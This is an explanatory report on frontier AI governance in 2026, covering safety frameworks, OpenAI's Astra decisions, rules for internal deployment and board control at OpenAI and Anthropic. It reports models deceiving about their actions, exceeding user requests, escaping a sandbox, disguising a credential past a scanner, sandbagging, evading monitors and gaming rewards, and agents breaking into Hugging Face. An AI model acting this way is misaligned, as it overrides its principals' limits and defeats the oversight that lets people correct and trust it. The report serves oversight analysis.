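The case against open weights is strongest for models with dangerous abilities, because publication is permanent and users can train away the safeguards. Sometimes users can get past the safeguards without any training. When DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of the institute's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times.

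### How long access limits last

Open models are now a few months behind closed ones. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the average gap in general ability at about three months in October 2025 and four months in the first part of 2026. The gap in cybersecurity is wider. AISI found the leading open models six to ten months behind through most of 2025 and four to seven months behind in mid-2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI put GLM-5.3, the best open model on its cybersecurity index, six to seven months behind. The two organisations use different tests, so the gap has not necessarily widened since mid-2026. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

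A few months can still matter, depending on how defenders use them. Suppose a closed model gains the ability to find a new class of flaw, and open models follow six months later. If it takes two months to give the right defenders access and three more to repair the software, they finish a month before open models catch up. If the gap is only four months, attackers have the ability a month before the repairs are done. If defenders cannot use the extra time to remove the weakness, the limits mostly postpone the danger.

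In October, Epoch AI reported an example of the danger. Open-source developers often publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. GLM-5.3 turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. Anthropic had restricted Mythos Preview in April partly because the model could build attacks on Firefox.

Once open models catch up, security researchers and criminals whom a closed model refuses can download an open one that will do the job. Developers therefore have a good case for restricting abilities that open models lack, but that case becomes much weaker once an open model has the same abilities.

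## Capability thresholds and the decision to release

A developer that wants to restrict a dangerous ability must first decide whether its model has it. Most large developers have a safety framework that describes how they make that judgement and what they will do next. In August 2026, OpenAI faced the hardest test of its framework so far when it could not rule out that a model called Astra had reached the framework's highest threshold for cybersecurity, "Critical". It released Astra 27 days later. In late September it cancelled the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of how the model behaved, which capability thresholds do not measure.

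### The parts of a safety framework

A framework begins with a list of dangers. According to METR, the most common are biological weapons, cyberattacks and automated AI research. Some developers add others, such as harmful manipulation at Google DeepMind. A danger missing from the list has no threshold, so no test result can trigger a response to it. In April 2025 OpenAI moved persuasion out of its framework and left it to usage rules and misuse investigations. *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, which announced the change, also lists several areas where OpenAI was still working out how to measure the risk, including sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test.

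The developer then sets one or more thresholds for each danger. OpenAI has two. A "High" model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a "Critical" one could open new routes. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. The first is to find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" (hardened means given extra protection against attack) and build working attacks on them without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

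Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines each level as the minimum abilities a model would need to do so. xAI and the start-up Magic rely more heavily on benchmark scores. Outsiders can check a score more easily than a description of abilities, but the score is useful only if the benchmark tests abilities relevant to the harm.

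OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives an example of how scores become a classification. To decide whether Astra was High in biology, staff gave it four tests of laboratory knowledge and compared its scores with levels based on human experts.

| Test | Level that points to High | Astra's score | Score if every refusal counts as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
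| Correcting published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on knowledge that is hard to find in print | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The last column counts refusals as correct, because safety training makes the model refuse some questions it could answer. This changed the result of the third test, so OpenAI found Astra above the level on three of the four tests. It treated Astra as High as a precaution, although it thought two of those three tests might have become too easy to be informative.

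The four biology tests for Critical are harder to interpret. In one, the model had to predict which bat coronaviruses could enter the cells of which mammals. Astra fell short on all four, but OpenAI acknowledged that it had difficulty setting the passing level for three of them and relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

Each threshold comes with required safeguards. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, these must ensure that the risks are "sufficiently minimized" before release and, for a Critical model, during development too. Finally, a framework sets a rule for what happens if the safeguards are missing. Meta promises to stop development if a model reaches its critical level and the company cannot reduce the risk. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is above an acceptable level.

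The three best-known frameworks divide the work as follows. The Google DeepMind version is the one that METR reviewed in December 2025.

| Framework | Thresholds | Who reviews | Who decides | Who can overrule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, Version 2 (April 2025) | High and Critical, for biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders | Senior leadership | The board, whose safety committee oversees the process |
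| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy, Version 3.4 (July 2026) | Levels for several dangers, including novel chemical and biological weapons | Internal experts and colleagues, with outside review of some reports | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, where the policy requires their approval |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework, Version 3.0 | Critical Capability Levels for misuse, AI research and misalignment | Internal councils | Internal councils | No separate body named |

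All three companies decide internally whether to release a model, but reaching a threshold has different consequences at each. OpenAI requires itself to add safeguards at each threshold. Anthropic did the same until it replaced its promise to pause. Its staff have since weighed the evidence in a risk report instead, and its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) keeps that arrangement. Staff can consider more in a report than under a fixed rule, but executives also have more room to conclude that the risk is acceptable.

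### From test result to launch

OpenAI describes the first steps of its process in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document written in 2026 to meet Californian and European law. Staff start with automated tests. A low score can help rule out a threshold, but a high score does not prove that the model has crossed it, so staff then look for other evidence, such as attacks by human experts or trials by outside testers. They treat any result as a minimum, because the same model may perform better with better tools or prompts. OpenAI has sometimes acted as if a model had crossed a threshold when staff could not rule it out.

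Staff then write up the model's capabilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group reviews both and recommends whether to go ahead. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation. The company records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what changes would invalidate that conclusion. A board committee oversees the process. An employee who finds something alarming therefore has to persuade the advisory group, which then has to persuade the company's leadership.

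OpenAI calls its decision on whether a model has reached a capability threshold "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". This is sensible when every test has flaws, but it also means that an outsider who knew all the scores could not work out what OpenAI would decide.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI reorganised the staff who assess catastrophic risks. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relayed a *Financial Times* report that the company had disbanded the team that did this work. OpenAI denied disbanding it. In both accounts, senior staff each handle one subject, such as biology or cybersecurity. According to OpenAI, they all report to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Specialists may judge their own subject better this way, but if no single team follows all the risks, more depends on Jain.

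### Astra reaches "Critical"

OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which was still in development. It had reached that conclusion only the night before, after several days of internal tests and expert assessment. Although still uncertain, the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, tightened the protection of the weights and extended automated monitoring to every use of the model as an agent. It also said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the right safeguards were in place.

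The framework gave OpenAI little guidance on what those safeguards should be. In April 2025 the critique *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* had pointed out that the company had not yet specified its responses to Critical thresholds. OpenAI therefore had to settle many of the requirements when it already had a valuable model that would have to meet them.

By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws, but this was weaker evidence than it looked because Astra had probably seen some of those flaws in training. In one task it failed to exploit the assigned flaw and used a different one from memory. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a second test built from 20 flaws that became public more recently. Astra far outperformed its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on this test and used two flaws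 that nobody had reported.

The trials against real software were more persuasive. Experts gave Astra a goal, the source code and ordinary research tools, but were not allowed to suggest ideas. After 29 hours it had a working attack on a widely used browser. The experts then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the public version's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

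The security company Irregular tested Astra separately and got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, against 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found previously unknown flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it did not break into any fully hardened target and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. OpenAI's definition of Critical requires success against "many" hardened systems, and OpenAI described two. It could have defended a lower classification, so choosing Critical was cautious.

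That classification did not prevent a release, because the framework allows OpenAI to release a Critical model if its safeguards are good enough. The company judged that they were, and released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September as its most capable widely available model. It attached several conditions:

- Ordinary users got the model with its full cyber safeguards, which OpenAI expected to interrupt some legitimate work.
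- A small group of testers got access for advanced security work, and OpenAI planned to widen this through Daybreak Blue. In OpenAI's tests, Blue raised the share of requests for a demonstration attack that Astra completed from 2.4% to 92%. Astra still completed only 3.5% of the most advanced requests.
- Accounts that OpenAI considered risky got a version that refuses more.
- Automated monitors read the model's reasoning and actions when it used tools, and could stop a task.

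The evidence for the safeguards was mixed. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of trick requests for help with cyberattacks, while GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI measured these rates without the filters that screen requests in the actual product. An attacker who made ten independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.915^10), so much still depends on the other safeguards. With the filters on, four outside firms found no jailbreak that met the criteria for a serious one. OpenAI's own searches did find new jailbreaks, and the company added countermeasures.

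The monitoring is harder to assess. It runs alongside the model's work, so a harmful action can happen before the monitor intervenes. The monitors also depend on the model's written reasoning, and Astra has more control over what it writes there than GPT-5.6 Sol had. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded, and it could deliberately do badly on tests without being detected. OpenAI points out that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to hide. Astra otherwise behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In one experiment, OpenAI gave the models a very hard task and a chance to attack the surrounding security system instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted the attack in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

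So OpenAI was relying more on reading a model's reasoning just as that reasoning had become less reliable. No threshold in the Preparedness Framework covers this problem, because the framework tracks only biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The executives could consider it, but the thresholds didn't require them to respond.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next decision was not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. On 28 September it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report of the decision. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model showed what the company considered high levels of deception about its own actions, and that it went beyond what users had asked for without checking back with them.

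Beaumont (2026), in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, adds that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks. Customers want persistence, since an agent that gives up easily is of little use. But a persistent agent also has more opportunities to get round obstacles that someone put there on purpose. OpenAI had seen this in July. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks produced new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access.

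Capability thresholds concern what a model can do, but GPT-6.1 Astra failed because of what it tended to do. Two models with the same hacking skill can differ greatly in how often they hack without permission. OpenAI had recognised this problem on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), where it promised to revise its Preparedness Framework and require stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. The cancellation looks like an early use of that stricter standard, but OpenAI did not say how much deception it would have accepted.

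The decision is evidence that safety staff can stop a product, because OpenAI gave up a launch that was only weeks away. But it was an easier decision than most, because the company already had GPT-6 Astra on sale and had just paused training of its most advanced models, and AI executives were due to meet the US president the next day to discuss safety. A better test would be a decision about a model the company badly needed, made when few people were watching.

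### Where the process can fail

Poor tests can mislead everyone who relies on them later. OpenAI retired one of its biology tests partly because some versions of the model had used a variable name containing "single_true" to work out how many answers were correct. This kind of flaw inflates scores and causes false alarms. Missing a dangerous capability is worse and harder to notice, because nobody has a reason to recheck a model that passed a safety test. Six days after releasing Astra, OpenAI updated the system card to warn, correctly, that a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

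Deadlines make this worse. The company spent several weeks strengthening Astra's safeguards and delayed parts of its development, but outsiders learned only two days before the release that the model had reached Critical. That gave them almost no chance to challenge the conclusion that it was safe enough. Staff are also pressed for time, because a team that finds a problem a week before launch has only that week to build the strong case it needs for a delay.

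Vague wording matters most in close cases. Reasonable people can disagree about how many hardened systems count as "many", and even more about when a company has "sufficiently minimized" a risk. The second judgement decides whether the product goes on sale, so a company can apply its thresholds strictly and still release whatever it likes by judging its safeguards generously. OpenAI's published evidence is not enough to tell whether it did this with Astra.

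Close cases at OpenAI and Anthropic then go to executives who can accept or reject the safety advice, but who are also responsible for revenue and have to worry about customers, investors and rivals. The financial costs of caution appear quickly and are easy to measure. For example, OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers. The harm from a wrong release is uncertain and may come much later. Even an honest executive may therefore give the costs of caution too much weight, particularly when test results are ambiguous.

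A safety review also fails if people bypass it. In 2022 Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 on some Bing users in India before a joint OpenAI–Microsoft safety board had approved it. *The New York Times* reported the test in 2024. Microsoft at first denied using the model, then confirmed that it had.

Safeguards can also have gaps when no one has broken a rule. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2026 that it had concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run or test in which models used tools. It extended the monitoring after its agents broke into Hugging Face.

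After OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, several academics asked why the decision was the company's to make. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision but said such choices should not depend solely on a company's voluntary process. He wanted independent oversight and a way to find out how OpenAI had decided. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield called for enforceable limits set by governments. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared the model to a car whose brakes sometimes fail, which nobody would expect the maker to sell. He cautioned, however, that the published information did not show how likely this model was to cause harm.

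Companies can fairly reply that they know their models best and can act fastest. OpenAI restricted work on Astra within about a day of its finding, and few regulators could match that. But speed matters mainly for stopping something dangerous. A company could keep the power to halt a model on its own and still need outside agreement to release one. That would delay some harmless releases, and the outside reviewer would need enough access and expertise to reach its own conclusions.

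## Rules for models used only inside the company

An outside veto over releases would do little to govern how a company's own staff use a model in the weeks or months before its release. They may use it for the company's most sensitive work, such as writing the code that trains its successor, and give it permissions that no customer's version would have. Few outsiders see this use. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), one developer reported that outside testers had finished some of their work before broad internal use, including all their tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend. Another reported that outside testing finished only after broad internal use.

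### Why a leading company may keep its best model

Stix and colleagues argued in 2025 that a leading company may prefer not to share a model that speeds up AI research. Suppose, for example, that the company is six months' work ahead of its nearest rival, and a new internal model makes its research 50% faster. Over the next year it does 18 months' work and the rival does 12, so its lead doubles to 12 months. If it had sold the model and the rival had gained the same speed, both would have done 18 months' work and the lead would still be six months.

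Releasing a model also lets rivals see what is possible and imitate its answers. Stix and colleagues therefore expected companies to release less as the race tightened. This has not clearly happened, since OpenAI and Anthropic both released strong models throughout 2026. They need the revenue, and keeping a better programming model private has limited benefit because it cannot speed up slow research experiments much. But a company can still sell a good model while keeping a better one for internal use.

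Stix and colleagues worried that a scheming model that did AI research could influence its successors while gaining access to more of the company's computers. They also worried that, even if the model did exactly what its owners wanted, a company whose research accelerated in private could become very powerful before any government noticed.

"AI Behind Closed Doors", a 2025 report from Apollo Research, draws on precedents from industries that handle pathogens, new chemicals and pesticides, where rules also limit who may use dangerous material inside an organisation. It recommends that AI companies test models for scheming before using them internally, set levels of access for staff, and let selected government agencies read system cards for internal models. It also recommends a dedicated team and a separate board to supervise internal use, and emergency plans made jointly with governments.

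### OpenAI's pause of a long-running model

Much of this was a forecast in 2025. On 20 July 2026 OpenAI described a real case involving a general-purpose model designed to work alone for very long periods. Earlier models usually stopped when they met a barrier in their sandbox, but this one often kept trying.

In one test, staff gave an unreleased OpenAI model a task based on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. They told the model to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's own instructions asked for entries on the public website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox and posted an entry on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the entry, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in a series of record-breaking submissions. One of these came from another company's test of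 Opus 4.7, a model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

In another task, the model disguised a login credential to get it past an automatic scanner. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable by itself. Tests run before internal use had missed this behaviour, so the company paused access. It then built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause the work.

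OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and staff judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have shut down every process the model could stop on its machine, but the command timed out. The replay was a limited check, partly because the model might not misbehave the same way twice. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious evasion over the next several weeks.

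This is good evidence for introducing a model in stages inside the company as well as outside it.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that it had deliberately left these safeguards off during a cybersecurity test to measure the models' full abilities (OpenAI, 2026). Between 11 and 13 July, agents in that test broke into Hugging Face to look for the test's answers, although nobody had told them to. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out much of the break-in, so a review before public release would not have examined it.

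The technical report that OpenAI published in August shows that staff had several earlier chances to intervene.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board |
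| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected suspicious network activity, which staff traced to the cybersecurity test | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | Staff found that someone had taken control of an internal service | They took the service offline and made repairs, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Staff stopped the test and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

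Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

The monitoring tools gave warnings before the break-in, but staff did not see how serious they were. In a test of hacking ability, an alert about hacking is easy to explain away. The people who knew about the message board and the people responsible for incidents also had different information, so neither group had good reason to stop the test.

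The test encouraged cheating. No model had ever solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some may have been impossible. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* also notes that training had sometimes rewarded agents for exploiting their environment. OpenAI found this only when it reviewed the training records, which showed that the behaviour had become more common during one of the runs that produced the research model.

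A company can't reliably withdraw an internal model unless it knows where every copy is running. In this case, stopping the models took longer than stopping the test. By 23 July staff had reported shutting down all work with that family of research models, but they later found another version, which they shut down on 29 July.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is plausible, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident. An earlier alert also helps only if staff act on it, and staff had received an alert two weeks before the break-in.

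The incident raised the question of whether OpenAI's models had already reached Critical, the company's highest threshold, which requires safeguards even during development. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that on a plain reading they had. OpenAI did not answer Fortune's questions about this. It later wrote in its technical report that the incident had shown agents could "successfully attack hardened production environments", which is close to the framework's description of Critical. But on 7 August, the model OpenAI identified as possibly Critical was Astra.

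Outside investigators arrived at OpenAI only after the damage had occurred. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at the company's premises to understand what the agents had done. California later sued OpenAI over the incident.

### OpenAI's new rules

After the break-in, OpenAI stopped its frontier models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. Staff then examined each workload (a training run, test or other job) before letting it resume. The rules OpenAI published on 18 August were strictest for jobs involving Astra or cybersecurity. Many Astra jobs were still waiting for approval at that point.

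Approving jobs one by one makes sense because the same model can be fairly safe when it summarises documents and dangerous when it takes a hacking test. But the training that produces a model also needs approval. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring developers to document the safety of any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error with rewards) before continuing it. Ideally, they would do this with a safety case like those used in aviation and nuclear power, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. OpenAI was still working on a framework for this.

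The August rules also limit what a model can reach. OpenAI now runs risky code in stronger sandboxes and separates those jobs from the internet, so that breaking one barrier should not be enough to escape. It has also cut back standing privileges, the permissions an account keeps whether or not its current task needs them.

The monitoring starts with simple detectors that inspect the model's internal activity each time it produces a token (a word or part of a word). They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes after the system finds something concerning. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes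 that the alarm is false.

The new rule reverses the position on 27 June, when the test continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Doubt is now a reason to pause, but people still have to do the pausing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes an immediate halt after 30 minutes, which is stronger than OpenAI's own wording. An hour could pass between detecting a problem and deciding to pause, and the long-running model had needed only an hour to find a way out of its sandbox.

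By November OpenAI had added faster controls. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out separate measures for research, internal deployment and public release. The Japanese-language article *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) reports that OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection, and that work stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. When someone orders a research job to stop, the model's output ends within 35 seconds.

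False alarms may make the rules hard to keep. Suppose the monitors check a million sessions a day and wrongly raise a top-level alarm in one of every 50,000. Staff would receive 20 false alarms a day, and if each took half an hour to resolve, they would spend ten hours a day on them. People in that position will be tempted to dismiss alarms quickly or make the detectors less sensitive. OpenAI has already adjusted the safeguards on its long-running model to reduce unnecessary interruptions, although it says this did not weaken them.

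OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. Inference means running a model to produce answers, as opposed to adjusting its weights. If the covered work used half of the company's inference compute, monitoring would add about 10% to the total. A large company can afford this, but the expense is continual, and a rival that skips monitoring can spend the same money on research.

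According to the technical report, OpenAI also plans to define more clearly which behaviour staff must report upwards, and who may pause work, isolate systems or approve a restart. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody responds to an alarm. OpenAI's *Safety* page lists a related tool from November called Control Room, which tracks and stops AI workloads.

OpenAI's existing Safety Advisory Group and board committee oversee these changes. Stix and colleagues wanted a board dedicated to internal use, which would have more time to oversee it. Maheshwari and colleagues propose that a company write a risk report arguing that the use is safe whenever it starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Rules in California, New York and the European Union already call for reports on internal use.

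### Anthropic's 14-day wait

The most consequential internal use of a model is to build a stronger one. If AI systems did this with little human involvement, each generation could produce the next faster than people could check it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent this and announced voluntary steps toward the same end. Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting a new model help build more capable ones.

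A two-week wait should be enough to find common failures. If staff ran 20,000 varied sessions a day, they would complete 280,000 in that time. By the 3/*p* rule, they would have a 95% chance of seeing a given failure if it occurs at least once in about 93,000 sessions. For a failure that occurs once in a million sessions, the chance would be only 24%. The worst cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview were rarer than that.

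Anthropic could run more sessions at once, but this would not reveal failures that take a long time to develop. Only four three-day tasks can run one after another in two weeks, which leaves almost no time to fix a problem and test again. If a model subtly damaged the training data for its successor, the effects might not appear until the successor existed. A model that recognises tests could also behave well for the full two weeks.

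The Hugging Face incident shows how slowly people can put evidence together. OpenAI stopped the test nearly eight weeks after the agents' behaviour was first seen inside the company. A 14-day wait starting from that first sighting would have ended more than a month before the break-in.

The company usually loses little work during the wait, which makes the wait easier to keep under competition. Staff can continue to use the previous model, so the company loses only the extra speed the new one would have provided. If the new model would make research 10% faster, the company loses about 1.4 days' work during a 14-day wait. If it would make research 50% faster, the company loses seven days' work during the same wait, and would lose 30 to 45 days' work during the proposed legal wait of 60 to 90 days. The pressure to shorten the wait is therefore greatest when a model is a large improvement, which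 is also when staff have the most to learn about it.

### The debate over keeping models internal

By November 2026, employees at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to use future frontier models only inside the companies. Mills reported that some insiders wanted to stop training new models altogether. Her sources said that models were getting better at gaming the rewards used in training. The most advanced internal models had also sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version for the people checking it.

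Some people saw keeping the strongest models inside the companies as a solution. Outsiders could still benefit through products for science, mathematics and business. But the risks of theft and of harmful actions by the models would remain. Several employees also said that executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, but did not say how it would use a model it never released. An Anthropic spokesperson addressed internal use more directly, saying that the company's responsibility "starts in training and covers how we use models ourselves".

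A company that kept its best model private for safety would also gain the research advantage that Stix and colleagues described, so outsiders could not easily tell which motive led to the decision. How the company used the model would be better evidence than its stated reasons. If the company thought the model was too hard to control for public release, it should also be reluctant to use the model to build the next one.

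## Boards, trusts and employees who object

Employees who think executives are underestimating a risk can take their case to the board of directors. Anthropic's *The Long Term Benefit Trust* explains that at most companies, the board selects and oversees the chief executive and other leaders, who hire and manage the staff. A board can therefore dismiss a chief executive who ignores its warnings. It can also order management to hold back a model and demand the test results it needs to make that decision.

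Directors usually serve part-time and learn most of what they know from the executives they oversee. Executives may leave out bad news or not have heard it themselves, as when the leaders responsible for incidents at OpenAI did not know about the agents' message board.

A board that intervenes also needs the company to keep working afterward, but investors can withhold money and staff can leave. In 2023, investors and staff used those two threats to defeat a board that had the legal right to act.

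### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In 2023 a nonprofit's board controlled OpenAI's business, and investors had no vote in choosing the directors. On 17 November the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying, without giving examples, that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft, which had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to accept unless the board resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it too, although he had voted for the dismissal as a director. Altman returned after four days, and most of the directors who had removed him left (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

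People still disagree about why the board removed Altman. A law firm's independent review attributed the removal to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about safety. It found that the board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes, and that directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because directors who cannot trust the chief executive's reports cannot oversee safety, even if no particular model worries them.

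The employees' motives are also hard to separate. Many probably thought the board had made a mistake, especially because it would not explain itself. But the crisis endangered a planned sale of some of the employees' shares, which valued the company at about $86 billion.

Staff and a large investor acting together can therefore reverse a board's decision within days. This is weaker evidence about whether a board can stop a release, because a three-month delay to one model affects employees much less than losing a popular chief executive, and few would resign over it.

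### OpenAI's foundation and safety committee

OpenAI's investors later wanted a more conventional company. OpenAI at first planned to end the nonprofit's control, but dropped that part of the plan in May 2025 after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. In October 2025 it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, owns 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every director.

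The attorneys general attached conditions to the deal. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order changes to safety procedures. It can also halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds.

Unless the committee uses this power, however, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough. If the committee is unsure, or hears of a problem too late, the release goes ahead.

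Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement offers stronger protection than earlier proposals, but that with so much overlap "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits." Two foundation directors are further removed from the business. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined that board in September 2026 and observes the company's board without a vote.

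### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, but it divides control of the board between an outside trust and its founders. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of five directors, then two, then three. The trust now elects four of seven, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The trustees have no financial stake in the company. They serve one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, and choose new trustees.

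Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. If most of the founders cannot agree, the share's votes follow those of ordinary shareholders (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share lapses once the group holding it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

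The trust's majority of four seats out of seven is less secure than it looks. One of the four seats requires additional approval. One of them was also vacant in early October 2026, when *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed the directors, leaving three chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the rules then in force, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, normally broke ties, so he could have cast the deciding vote if the board had split evenly over whether to overrule him on a release.

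The trustees have little direct power over releases. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, reports that, according to the company's stock market filing, they have no authority over strategy or daily management. They must approve risk reports that rely heavily on the comparison with rivals, but otherwise they can only advise the directors or replace those they elected. The directors, not the trustees, would have to overrule Amodei. Kevin Frazier, a law lecturer at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit requirement for management to refer such decisions to the board. He called the choice of trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals."

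Four trustees were in office when Anthropic filed to go public:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs a global health organisation
- Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank
- Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US central bank
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who advises the government on national security

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) puts AI safety first among the kinds of expertise the trust should have, yet none of the four trustees became known for work in that field. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. He also points out that the founders can overrule it with the support of employees, who will receive shares that carry votes on a few specified matters. The trustees may be excellent at noticing evasive executives or a poor process, but they would need help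 to judge whether a model had deliberately done badly on a test.

### Ordinary control at Google, Meta and xAI

The other large American developers have no comparable trust or foundation. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold about half the votes at its parent company, Alphabet. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026.

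| Developer | Who chooses the directors | Who normally decides on a release | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, whose directors choose their own successors | Chief executive or a person he designates | The foundation's safety committee, or the board |
| Anthropic | The trust elects four, and the founders' share decides the other three | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | The board, and in one kind of case the trust |
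| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly Page and Brin | Internal councils | Alphabet's management or board |
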